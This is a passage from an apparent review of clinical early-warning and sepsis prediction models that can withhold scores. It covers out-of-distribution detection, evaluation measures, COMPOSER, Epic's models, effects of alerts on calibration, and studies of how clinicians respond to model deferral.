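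However, the models predicted deaths well in eICU, so an abstention rule that flagged every eICU patient as unfamiliar would have withheld thousands of useful scores. For emergency admissions, the scores were poor even though the patients did not look unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity therefore does not reliably indicate a poor score, and a test of abstention needs to measure the errors it prevents as well as the unfamiliar patients it detects.

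Feng and colleagues had seen the same weakness in a mortality model trained only on patients up to the age of 40. A rule that abstained on high entropy accepted 97.2% of patients in both the younger and older groups, although the prediction loss was about four times as high for the older group (0.903 against 0.220). Adding a detector for unusual records cut acceptance of older patients to 74.1%, but 8.3% of the younger ones were then rejected. The loss on the older patients whom the model scored was still high, at 0.809.

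Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the comparison with 24 detection methods, more recent networks and newer versions of the data. They confirmed that differences between databases are now easy to detect. The best methods had a detection AUROC of 1.00 when trained on eICU and 0.998 when trained on MIMIC-IV. Differences within a database remained hard:

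- With training patients over 70, no method could reliably recognise younger ones. Detection was close to chance in both databases.
- With white patients in eICU as the training group, the best of the methods that model the training records reached 0.61 on patients of other ethnicities.
- With training patients from the cardiovascular intensive care unit, the best of these methods reached 0.80 on patients from other units.

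Their results also qualify the older finding that networks are useless for detection. Confidence in the predicted outcome remained a poor signal, sometimes worse than chance. But distances computed from the network's internal summary of a patient, $h(x)$, worked well between databases. One such method takes the training patients with each outcome $c$, computes their average summary $\mu_c$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and measures

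$$d(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

A large distance means that the patient's summary lies far from those of both survivors and non-survivors, after adjusting for how much each entry normally varies. A recurrent network's hidden state could serve as $h(x)$, so the software could compute the distance every hour with little computation. A Transformer-based network was also much less prone to overconfidence than the other networks, and every detection method did better than chance with it.

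For early-warning models, this evidence supports using distance to catch gross changes, such as a new laboratory system or a move to another hospital. It gives little reason to expect an alarm when patients gradually become younger or are more often admitted as emergencies. To notice these slower changes, a hospital has to monitor the model's errors in each patient group.

### Measures that fit an alert system

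Accuracy and AUROC on the retained cases leave out the patients the software deferred. An evaluation for a ward has to follow all patients and count what staff would have received.

Events missed among retained patients come first because these patients get neither an alert nor a review. In the example there are 27 missed events, which is 3% of the 900 patients called safe and 54% of the 50 who deteriorate. Both percentages are needed because the first can look good whenever the event is rare. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that abstention made clinicians more likely to leave a condition untreated in an experiment with simulated patients, which is another reason to count misses separately from false alerts.

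Abstention rates should also be reported by outcome. The entropy rule in the example defers 46% of the patients who deteriorate (23 of 50) and 8% of those who do not (77 of 950). Deferral helps the 12 deteriorating patients who would otherwise have had no alert. For the other 11, it replaces a correct alert, which does harm if staff respond more slowly to a deferral than to an alert. The two counts should be reported together, because a high abstention rate among the sickest patients may reflect missed cases being flagged or correct alerts being replaced.

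The same counts are needed for each patient group, by age, sex, ethnicity, type of admission and diagnosis. An overall abstention rate of 10% could mean 8% for most patients and 40% for one group, whose members would in practice have no early-warning model for much of their stay. Equal rates do not prove fairness, as Feng and colleagues' 97.2% for both age groups shows. Small groups give weak evidence. If the software misses none of a group's 20 deteriorating patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

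A ward can estimate its alarm load more directly from **false alarms per patient-hour** than from specificity. With its threshold set for the best balance of sensitivity and PPV, Sadanandan's model caught 26.6% of deteriorations with a PPV of 25.1% and a specificity of 97.7%. At these rates, scoring 30 patients every hour with an event rate of 2.8% would produce about 21 alerts a day, 16 of them false, or 0.022 false alarms per patient-hour. The denominator should include the hours in which the software abstained. Otherwise, abstaining at night, when patients have few new measurements, could reduce the number of scored hours and change the reported alarm rate even if nurses heard the same alarms.

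Workload estimates have to count deferrals as well as alerts. On the same 30-bed ward, abstaining on only 5% of the hourly scores would produce 36 deferrals a day, more than all the alerts together. Software can merge repeated deferrals for one patient, so workload is better measured by the number of separate requests per nurse per shift and the minutes each takes. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) studied sepsis alerts using 85,160 patient encounters from eight New York hospitals. It found that when staff time is limited, a model with a higher AUROC can make the whole system less effective than a model with a lower one, even if each uses the best threshold for the staff available.

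**Lead time** is the interval between the first alert and the event. Abstention can shorten it. If a model would have alerted at 2 a.m. but abstains until a laboratory result arrives at 5 a.m., and the patient goes to intensive care at 8 a.m., the lead time falls from six hours to three. Evaluations need to count missed events as having a lead time of zero. Suppose a model without abstention warns of five events 10, 8, 6, 1 and 1 hours ahead, a median of 6. If abstention suppresses the last two alerts and the evaluation leaves those events out, the median rises to 8 hours, although the model is worse because it now misses two events.

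All these measures depend on the unit of counting. If the software alerts for six hours in a row before one deterioration, counting by window gives six correct alerts. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) instead matches alerts to events one to one, so only one of the six counts as correct and the PPV for this patient is 1 in 6. Merging the six into one episode gives a PPV of 100%. Windows are suitable for checking calibration, episodes for estimating how often a nurse has to respond, and patients for counting missed events.

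Counting by patient matters most for abstention because abstentions, like errors, can cluster in a few patients. A patient with an unusual disease, for example, is likely to look unusual at every hour. An evaluation should therefore report what share of patients the software never scored and how many of those patients deteriorated. Confidence intervals should also come from resampling whole patients.

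## Sepsis and deterioration models in hospital use

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, can withhold a score, and nurses have used its alerts in two emergency departments. Most hospitals use models that always return a score, such as the sepsis and deterioration models that Epic Systems supplies with its electronic health records. Studies of both kinds have followed patients while the models were in use, and some have measured deaths, but none has compared a model that abstains with the same model made to return a score every time.

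### How COMPOSER decides whether to give a score

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed COMPOSER to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. Every hour it takes in 34 vital signs and laboratory values, their recent trends, and a few items such as age and length of stay. It is a small feedforward network rather than a recurrent one, so it has no hidden state and receives information about earlier hours only through inputs such as the trends.

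The first layer shrinks old measurements. It multiplies each value by

$$f(\delta) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\alpha^2 \delta / 24}}$$

where $\delta$ is the number of hours since the measurement and $\alpha$ is a constant that the network learns for each variable. A fresh value keeps its full weight, and the weight falls towards zero with age. The software first rescales every variable so that its average is zero, so shrinking a value moves it towards the average patient. With $\alpha = 1$, where training starts, a lactate result two standard deviations above average enters as 2.0 when new, 1.75 after six hours, 1.08 after a day and 0.19 after three days.

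This lets the network account for the age of a value without giving it measurement frequency as a direct input. Staff measure sicker patients more often, but how much more often depends on the hospital, so a model that relies on measurement frequency may fail at another hospital.

A second layer compresses the weighted inputs into 40 numbers. COMPOSER then compares these with two stored sets of training windows, one from patients who were about to develop sepsis and one from patients who were not. It measures how unusual a window is by its total cosine similarity to the stored examples:

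$$\eta_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}$$

Here $H_i$ is the list of 40 numbers for window $i$, and a higher $\eta_i$ means a less typical window. For each set, the p-value is the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new window. If both p-values are 5% or less, COMPOSER labels the window indeterminate and gives no risk score. For example, if 30 of 1,000 septic examples and 400 of 1,000 non-septic examples are at least as unusual as the new window, the p-values are 3% and 40%. Only one is 5% or less, so COMPOSER scores the patient.

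The formula adds up similarities to all the examples, so it in effect compares the new window with the average direction of the set, which can penalise small groups. If 40 of the 1,000 non-septic examples come from patients with a rare pattern of results, a new patient with exactly that pattern gets a p-value of about 4% for that set. COMPOSER could reject this patient even though the set contains 40 close matches.

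If a recurrent network applied this test to its hidden state, the rejections might last longer, because a hidden state can still reflect an odd result from two days earlier.

### Why 5% is not an error rate

To choose which windows COMPOSER stores as examples, Shashikumar and colleagues tried different limits on how much data a window could lack and how wrong the network's score for it could be. They kept the limits that gave the best F2 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV with more weight on sensitivity. If the stored windows were a random sample, a 5% test would reject about 5% of familiar windows, and COMPOSER should reject even fewer, since a window needs only one match to be accepted. Because the windows were selected, these rates may not hold.

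The stored windows are therefore more complete and easier to classify than those of ordinary patients, so the two are not exchangeable. In the intensive care data, COMPOSER rejected 24.6% to 27.8% of non-septic windows, about five times the nominal 5%. That 5% is a tuned setting, and a hospital cannot treat it as a limit on mistakes. Even with a random sample, the guarantee would limit only how often COMPOSER rejects familiar windows, not how many septic patients it misses.

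Selecting for low error also means that "indeterminate" covers patients who are hard to classify as well as patients unlike the training data. The selection leaves out non-septic patients whom the network scores as septic, so a new patient of this kind has fewer matches and is more likely to be rejected. That probably prevents some false alarms.

COMPOSER's scores are not probabilities either. Its training batches held equal numbers of septic and non-septic windows, whereas about 4% of real intensive care windows were septic. If the network were perfectly calibrated on the balanced batches, a score of 0.6 would mean a real risk of about 6%. The validation measured ranking and alerts but did not assess calibration.

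### The 2021 validation

COMPOSER was trained and tested on data from 515,720 patients in the intensive care units and emergency departments of two health systems, one in San Diego and the other at Emory University in Atlanta. The training set contained about 93,000 of the San Diego patients. Nearly 90% of the remaining patients were from Emory, so the test was largely external. The AUROC was between 0.925 and 0.953 in every group. COMPOSER marked about 20% of non-septic windows and 8% of septic ones as indeterminate.

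In a 20-bed intensive care unit, a rejection rate of 25% means about 120 indeterminate windows a day, compared with about 15 false alarms a day at the rate Shashikumar and colleagues measured in San Diego. Staff could not review 120 extra windows a day, so an indeterminate label is likely to have the same effect as no alarm. The developers concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest splitting the label into categories by the underlying score and the amount of missing data, each with its own recommendation, such as ordering laboratory tests.

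The study did not include ordinary wards, and the developers say COMPOSER is not optimised for them. Ward staff measure vital signs and order blood tests less often, so the model might reject many more windows there.

At Emory, COMPOSER had 85.5% fewer false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care than a plain feedforward network given the same inputs (0.043 against 0.296), and 77.9% fewer in the emergency department. Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label for the reduction, but COMPOSER also differs from the plain network in its input layer and in how it compresses the data, so the label may not account for all of it.

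Some of COMPOSER's reduction in false alerts probably came from changes other than abstention. In Emory's intensive care units, the plain network raised false alerts on 33.0% of non-septic windows and COMPOSER on 9.3%, a difference of 23.7 percentage points. COMPOSER rejected at most 27.8% of non-septic windows. For abstention to explain the whole difference, the plain network would need to have raised false alerts on at least 85% of those rejected windows, although it did so on only a third of non-septic windows overall.

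The reported PPVs are nearly equal, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the plain network, and do not fit the false-alarm figures. With 3% of windows septic and a specificity of 67.0%, the plain network's PPV could not exceed 8.6% even if it detected every septic window. The two sets of figures must be based on different ways of counting alerts or windows.

### Which windows the figures count

The same kind of check can show whether COMPOSER's figures include the indeterminate windows. In the first intensive care test set, 4.1% of the 157,527 windows were septic. At that prevalence, a sensitivity of 80.1% and a specificity of 93.0% imply a PPV of 33%, but the paper reports 38%. Leaving out the indeterminate windows would raise the PPV, because COMPOSER rejects non-septic windows about twice as often as septic ones. The next table repeats the calculation for all six test groups, with the published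 ranges of rejection rates.

| Test group | PPV if all windows count | PPV if only scored windows count | Reported PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego intensive care, first test | 33.0% | 36.0–37.4% | 38.0% |
| San Diego intensive care, later patients | 31.6% | 34.5–35.9% | 35.5% |
| Emory intensive care | 20.8% | 23.1–24.2% | 24.3% |
| San Diego emergency, first test | 37.4% | 38.4–39.9% | 20.1% |
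| San Diego emergency, later patients | 38.2% | 39.2–40.8% | 20.8% |
| Emory emergency | 27.0% | 27.9–29.2% | 13.4% |

In intensive care, the reported PPVs closely match those calculated from scored windows alone and are well above those calculated from all windows, which suggests that the metrics leave out abstentions. The emergency PPVs match neither calculation and are about half what the published counts imply. The emergency counts and PPVs probably use different definitions of a septic window, but the discrepancy remains unexplained.

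COMPOSER rejected 12.4% to 13.9% of septic windows in intensive care. If the intensive care metrics leave these windows out, the sensitivity of 80.1% applies only to septic windows that received a score, and counting the rejected windows as misses lowers it to about 70%.

In the median test group, COMPOSER rejected every septic window for only 1.1% of septic patients, and it raised at least one alert for more than 90% of septic patients in every group. Abstention is therefore more likely to delay an alert than to prevent it. The delay could matter in the emergency department, where the median alert came only 1.0 hour before clinicians suspected infection.

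### Before and after in two emergency departments

From December 2022, nurses in two San Diego emergency departments saw an alert when the score from the sepsis model COMPOSER crossed the threshold. They received about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and responded to more than half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the alert was introduced with 1,152 from the first 145 days after.

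In the later period, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with 11.4% predicted by a statistical model of the earlier trend, adjusted for season and patient mix. Boussina and colleagues therefore estimate that mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 fewer deaths. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments more often (53.4% against an expected 48.4%). Mortality fell significantly at one hospital, which serves many poorer patients, but did not change significantly at the other, a specialist referral centre.

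More than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would have risen without the alert. Before the alert, 10.3% of patients died, so the raw difference is 0.8 points, less than one standard error. The prediction could be right, since the later period ran from December to April, but it is based on less than two years of earlier data.

The number of septic patients also rose, from 7.2 a day to 7.9. The study's definition of sepsis requires orders for antibiotics and a blood culture, which an alert encourages, so the alert may have added milder cases to the count. At the old daily rate, there would have been about 110 fewer patients in the later period. If only 2% of those extra patients died, mortality among the rest was 10.3%, the same as before the alert. The main evidence against this explanation is that patients in the two periods were equally ill when sepsis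 began, with the same median organ failure score and lactate.

The study cannot isolate the effect of abstaining. The score, rejection test, alert and staff training were all in place for everyone in the later period, and there was no comparison group at the same time. Boussina and colleagues do not report how often COMPOSER returned an indeterminate result or what happened to those patients. They also studied only patients who had sepsis, whereas the rejection test is mainly meant to prevent false alarms in patients who do not. To measure the test's contribution, a hospital would have to compare COMPOSER with a version that scores every window, in different units or in alternating weeks.

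### A language model for the doubtful scores

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added another way of handling uncertainty. COMPOSER still runs its rejection test, but scores in the middle now go to a second stage:

1. Below 0.5, the software stays silent. From 0.75, it raises an alert at once.
2. Between 0.5 and 0.75, an open-source language model, Mixtral 8x7B, searches the patient's notes for signs such as fever, chest pain or a history of fluid loss. It answers each query three times and the majority counts.
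3. A calculator turns the signs into a likelihood for severe sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis.
4. The software raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the five likeliest conditions and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

This is the review band from decision theory, with an inexpensive language model as the reviewer. The band covers the scores at which alerts had a low positive predictive value that hardly changed with the score, and reviewing them took only about ten calls to the model a day.

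The team ran the system on 754 emergency patients in May and June 2024, without showing the alerts to staff. COMPOSER alone, with a threshold of 0.6, had a PPV of 25.1% at a sensitivity of 70.8%. Adding the language model raised the PPV to 58.2% at the same sensitivity and cut false alarms per patient-hour by three quarters. Much of the improvement came from ranking sepsis against other diseases, since the PPV was only 36.3% when the calculator considered sepsis alone. In earlier data, asking the language model directly whether a patient in the band had sepsis caught only 34.4% of septic patients.

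The 58.2% is inflated because the evaluation counted alerts differently for patients with and without sepsis. The software raises an alert if it ranks sepsis among the top five conditions. The evaluation counted any such alert as correct for a patient with sepsis, but for a patient without sepsis it counted a false alert only if sepsis ranked first. If the software ranked sepsis third for a patient who had only pancreatitis, the nurse would receive an alert that the evaluation did not count as false.

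The published rates imply about 98 correct alerts and about 70 false ones instead of 294. If a third of the 224 false alerts apparently eliminated had occurred but were not counted, the PPV would be about 40%, still a clear improvement on 25%.

All 754 patients had at least one score above 0.5. The sensitivity calculation leaves out septic patients whose scores never got that high, so the sensitivity is too high for both versions. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the false positives and agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so many false alerts had some use.

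### Epic's sepsis models

The first Epic Sepsis Model, used by hundreds of hospitals, was a weighted sum of its inputs. Its developer reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. A 2021 validation on 38,455 hospital stays found an AUROC of 0.63, with a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The 2021 COMPOSER paper reported a much higher AUROC for Epic's alert in San Diego (0.889 in intensive care), but the alert raised 4.6 times as many false alarms per patient-hour as COMPOSER.

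Version 2 uses boosted trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems that had just switched to version 2. Version 2 did better than version 1 in all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92.

With the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%. That threshold was 14 points out of 100 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so the same cutoff catches a different share of septic patients at each hospital. Only 2% to 4% of individual predictions above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis.

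Version 2 also abstains, although this isn't called abstention. Epic advises hospitals to discard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because these early scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour, who made up 9.8% of septic patients at Emory and 30.1% in Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity from 60% to 54% at Emory and 42% in Michigan.

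That is harsh on the model, because these patients already had antibiotics or cultures within the hour and an alert would have added little. But it shows that the performance lost to a rule based on missing data depends on how quickly the laboratory works. COMPOSER's rejection test also responds to missing data, so it probably depends on laboratory speed too.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of a retrained version 2 of a sepsis prediction model on 198,494 encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals. Under the definition used in training, 2.9% of patients had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the ECE was 0.05, so the average calibration error was larger than the average risk. The PPV never rose above 50%, even at the highest scores. At the threshold that best balanced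 sensitivity and specificity, more than a fifth of all patients would have triggered an alert, and 11.4% of those had sepsis.

The researchers then applied two other official definitions of sepsis to the same scores. Fewer patients met these definitions (1.2% and 2.0%), and PPVs fell to 6.8% and 5.9%. No score can be calibrated for all three definitions at once, so a hospital that checks a model against its quality-reporting data could find miscalibration that is absent under the definition used to train it.

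Whether one counts by patient or by prediction matters even more. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, again silently.

| Way of counting | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score per stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Every hour, sepsis within 8 hours | 0.62 | 4% |
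| Every hour, repeat alerts muted for 8 hours | 0.53 | not given |

The first method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for septic patients and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this overstates the model's performance, partly because patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for false alerts.

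Muting made the ranking almost random. A suggested explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often have an early alert that is technically false, which then silences the software shortly before sepsis begins. COMPOSER also mutes repeat alerts for six hours, and its published AUROCs already include this. Muting resembles abstention because the software withholds a result it has computed, but the reasons differ, so an evaluation should record muted hours separately from indeterminate ones.

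### When a score calls the rapid-response team

Epic's Deterioration Index is closer to a general early-warning score. It uses 31 clinical measures and updates every 15 minutes. Many hospitals have built a response around it, and outcome studies test the score and response together.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) followed 9,938 patients at Stanford. When the deterioration index reached 65 out of 100, the system alerted the nurse and the doctor, who met to go through a checklist. At that threshold, PPV and sensitivity were both about 20%, so about four in five alerts were false and about four in five events were missed. The intervention was still associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a rapid-response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest.

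The largest recent study covers 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals, where a score in the top tier triggers an automatic alert to the rapid-response team. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, which describes the 2026 paper, mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system. The share of stays with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The crude odds of death fell by 24% and the adjusted odds by 18%, so a change in the mix of patients explains part of the improvement.

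The hospitals trained staff at the same time as they added warnings to the record, and one of the senior researchers attributes the benefit to the partnership around the algorithm. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, an older study, found a similar drop among patients with alerts, from 22.0% to 17.3%, but with 669 patients it was not statistically significant.

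According to Becker's Hospital Review, the New Jersey system has three tiers: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59 and red from 60. It has no tier for patients the software cannot score reliably. A patient whose blood tests are overdue may therefore appear green, just like a patient with a full set of normal results. It is unknown whether a fourth tier would have saved more lives or only added work, because all of these hospitals used the score without one.

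NEJM Journal Watch summarises a randomised trial of a warning system that uses a different kind of signal, the entries nurses make in the record. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. Mortality was 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison because the units were randomly assigned and both groups of patients were in hospital at the same time.

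### How alerts change the outcomes they predict

Once staff act on a model's alerts, the outcomes that a hospital uses to check its calibration depend partly on its predictions.

Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 30%, and the alert threshold is 25%. Without alerts, 300 of them would deteriorate. The alerts lead to early treatment, which prevents 100 of these deteriorations, so the observed rate is 20%. The model now appears to overestimate risk because its alerts led to effective treatment. If the hospital recalibrates the model to the observed rate, similar patients get a score of 20%, the alerts stop, and 300 of every 1,000 deteriorate again.

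An alert can also cause the opposite error by making doctors suspect sepsis, because most definitions of sepsis require antibiotics and a blood culture. Suppose the alert leads doctors to order both for 100 more of the 1,000 patients, whose organs are failing for another reason. These patients are then recorded as septic. If the alert also prevents 100 real cases, the observed rate is 30% again, and the reliability diagram looks perfect because two large errors cancel out.

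The shape of the diagram can hint at the cause, because treatment prompted by alerts affects only patients above the threshold. If the points lie on the diagonal up to 25% and then drop below it, the alert is a more likely cause than the model. The drop would be less sharp where doctors also treat many patients without waiting for an alert.

A model's alerts are most likely to distort its measured calibration when the predicted outcome includes a response by staff. Epic's Deterioration Index predicts a combination of death, cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care and rapid-response calls. In New Jersey, the score now triggers a notification to the rapid-response team, so an alert can cause an event that counts as a correct prediction. At Stanford, the same kind of event became rarer. The index could therefore appear to underestimate risk in New Jersey and overestimate it at Stanford, even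 if the patients and scores were identical.

Clinicians' suspicion also enters the model's inputs, even without any alert. A worried doctor orders a lactate test, and both the order and the result raise the score. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this from data leakage because the order is in the record when the model runs, but the information exists only after someone has become suspicious. They cite a study of 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and care-team activity came close to the published performance of models with full records.

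For the first Epic model, the AUROC was 0.62 on all predictions made before sepsis and 0.47 on those made before any sign that doctors were planning treatment. Version 2's AUROC falls less when later predictions are excluded. It went from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when Wong and colleagues used only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. In Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues found no fall with predictions made before the order for antibiotics or cultures, but a fall from 0.89 to 0.75 with those made before the first lactate order. Yang and colleagues warn against treating such a drop as a measure of what clinical judgement contributes, because excluding later predictions also changes which patients remain and how common sepsis is among them.

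A COMPOSER score can mean something very different once doctors suspect sepsis. In the 2024 silent run, the PPV at a threshold of 0.6 was 25.1% among all patients studied, but 58.4% among those for whom doctors had just ordered antibiotics and a blood culture. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* treats a COMPOSER score of 6 or more, at the moment doctors suspect sepsis, as at least a 50% chance of it. If a 6 there corresponds to 0.6, that estimate is about right for the second group but about twice the PPV for all patients. Part of the difference comes from the definition of sepsis, because patients in the second group had already met half of the criteria.

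The same process may affect abstention, because a worried doctor orders more tests, which makes the record more complete and COMPOSER less likely to reject the window. This could partly explain why it rejected septic windows less than half as often as non-septic ones. If so, the model would abstain least often for patients whom somebody is already watching, and an alert that prompts blood tests would make the model less likely to abstain later.

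Yang and colleagues recommend running a model silently to measure timing, because this removes the effect of its alerts. The effect of ordinary care remains, since doctors still notice and treat sick patients. Wong and colleagues could not run version 2 silently because their hospitals depended on the alerts. They note instead that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch. But those hospitals had replaced one alert with another, so the comparison cannot show how much alerts had already changed the rate.

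After launching a model, a hospital can keep a group of patients without alerts. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients in four New York units, in which the software sent alerts for one group and only recorded them for the other. The recorded alerts identify patients with high scores who received ordinary care, so the hospital can check calibration on them and compare the two groups to estimate the effect of the alerts. The assignment was not random, however, so differences between the units could be mistaken for an effect of the alerts. The same design would work for abstention if the software recorded a score for every indeterminate window without showing it.

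## How clinicians respond to a model that says it is unsure

The value of abstention on a ward depends on what staff do when they get no score. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argued that medical models should be able to return "I don't know", much as a doctor with an unusual case asks a colleague. In their example, two patients have estimated risks of heart disease of 55% and 65%. When they refitted the model on 1,000 resampled datasets, the estimates had standard deviations of 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points respectively. They would therefore collect more information on the second patient before deciding. They expect abstention to make clinicians seek more data or expertise on doubtful cases and trust the model more on the others.

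*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* points out that tests on stored records usually assume that a clinician who gets no prediction decides as well as one who never had a model. Several experiments with people have tested this assumption.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of gathering information and judging the risk oneself. It can lead a doctor to treat a patient because of a false alert, or a nurse to skip a check because the score is low.

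In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how model predictions affected the diagnoses of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused it. Without a model, 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

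Explanations hardly improved accuracy when the model was biased. Half of the participants also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. For a biased model, the map might highlight low bone density instead of the lungs, which should have made a doctor suspicious. Even with the heat maps, accuracy with the biased models was 9.1 points below the baseline, and the 2.3-point improvement from adding them could be due to chance. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. Heat maps are not attention weights, but the result gives little reason to expect that highlighting the most heavily weighted hours would alert a nurse to a bad score.

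Clinicians can also rely on a model too little. In a web experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that they switched from a wrong judgement to the model's correct one in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own judgement in 86% of cases. The dermatologists had formed an opinion before they saw the model's advice, which may have made them less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

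Abstention could reduce automation bias by withholding misleading scores. A patient with few recent measurements may get a low score only because data are missing, and Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that labelling such cases indeterminate would prevent false confidence.

But when a model sometimes abstains, this implies that the scores it does give are reliable. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 healthcare professionals to judge breast cancer cases with a model's help. High confidence scores increased their trust and led them to over-rely on the model, which reduced their accuracy. Low confidence scores reduced their trust and their agreement with the model, and they took longer to decide. The study is small, but if giving a score on a ward has the same effect as showing high confidence, abstaining on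 some patients could make staff less likely to question the model's errors on the rest.

Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff who receive many needless alerts to respond more slowly to all alerts, or not at all. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an emergency doctor estimated that doctors in the department are already interrupted more than 20 times an hour, and said that inaccurate alerts on top of these become background noise.

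Abstention can reduce or worsen this fatigue, depending on which windows it affects and whether it prompts anyone. The opening example of 10,000 windows had 919 alerts, of which 240 (26%) were correct. If the software withholds 300 of the false alerts and 20 of the correct ones without prompting anyone, 37% of the remaining alerts are correct. If it instead keeps all its alerts and also asks for a review of 500 otherwise silent windows, the share of useful prompts falls to 17%, because only about 3 of those windows precede a deterioration if they are typical of the silent ones.

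### When the model withholds its prediction

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the effect of a deferral message on 198 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether each of 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80, and the researchers chose the set so that its predictions were right for exactly half. The participants did not know this. Each saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both the note and the prediction.

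Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest the note made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average, whether or not participants also saw the note.

The prediction did more harm than good because participants also struggled with the pictures that the model got wrong. On pictures that the model got right, most participants already agreed with it, so seeing the prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. On pictures that it got wrong, they were close to guessing, and the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. Participants also followed the prediction more often when they were less sure of their own answer.

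These results support hiding a score that the model flags as unreliable. However, missing an animal in the wildlife task was no worse than reporting a false sighting, whereas a hidden score on a ward may be the only warning that a patient is deteriorating. The benefit of hiding a score there has to outweigh the loss of some correct alerts.

The 2025 experiment on selective prediction, by many of the same researchers as the 2023 study, again used cases of acute respiratory failure, but its results were less favourable to abstention. The 259 clinicians each treated nine patients, the first three without a model. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either all of the model's predictions or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. Clinicians in the deferral group had to tick a box before continuing, to confirm that the model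 might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition.

The next table covers only the conditions for which the software would withhold its prediction, nearly all of them wrong.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld, with the message | 55% | 41% | 42% |

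Withholding the model's wrong predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra omissions. Clinicians who saw the message that the model was unsure left out 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than clinicians working without a model. They also rated the cases as slightly harder.

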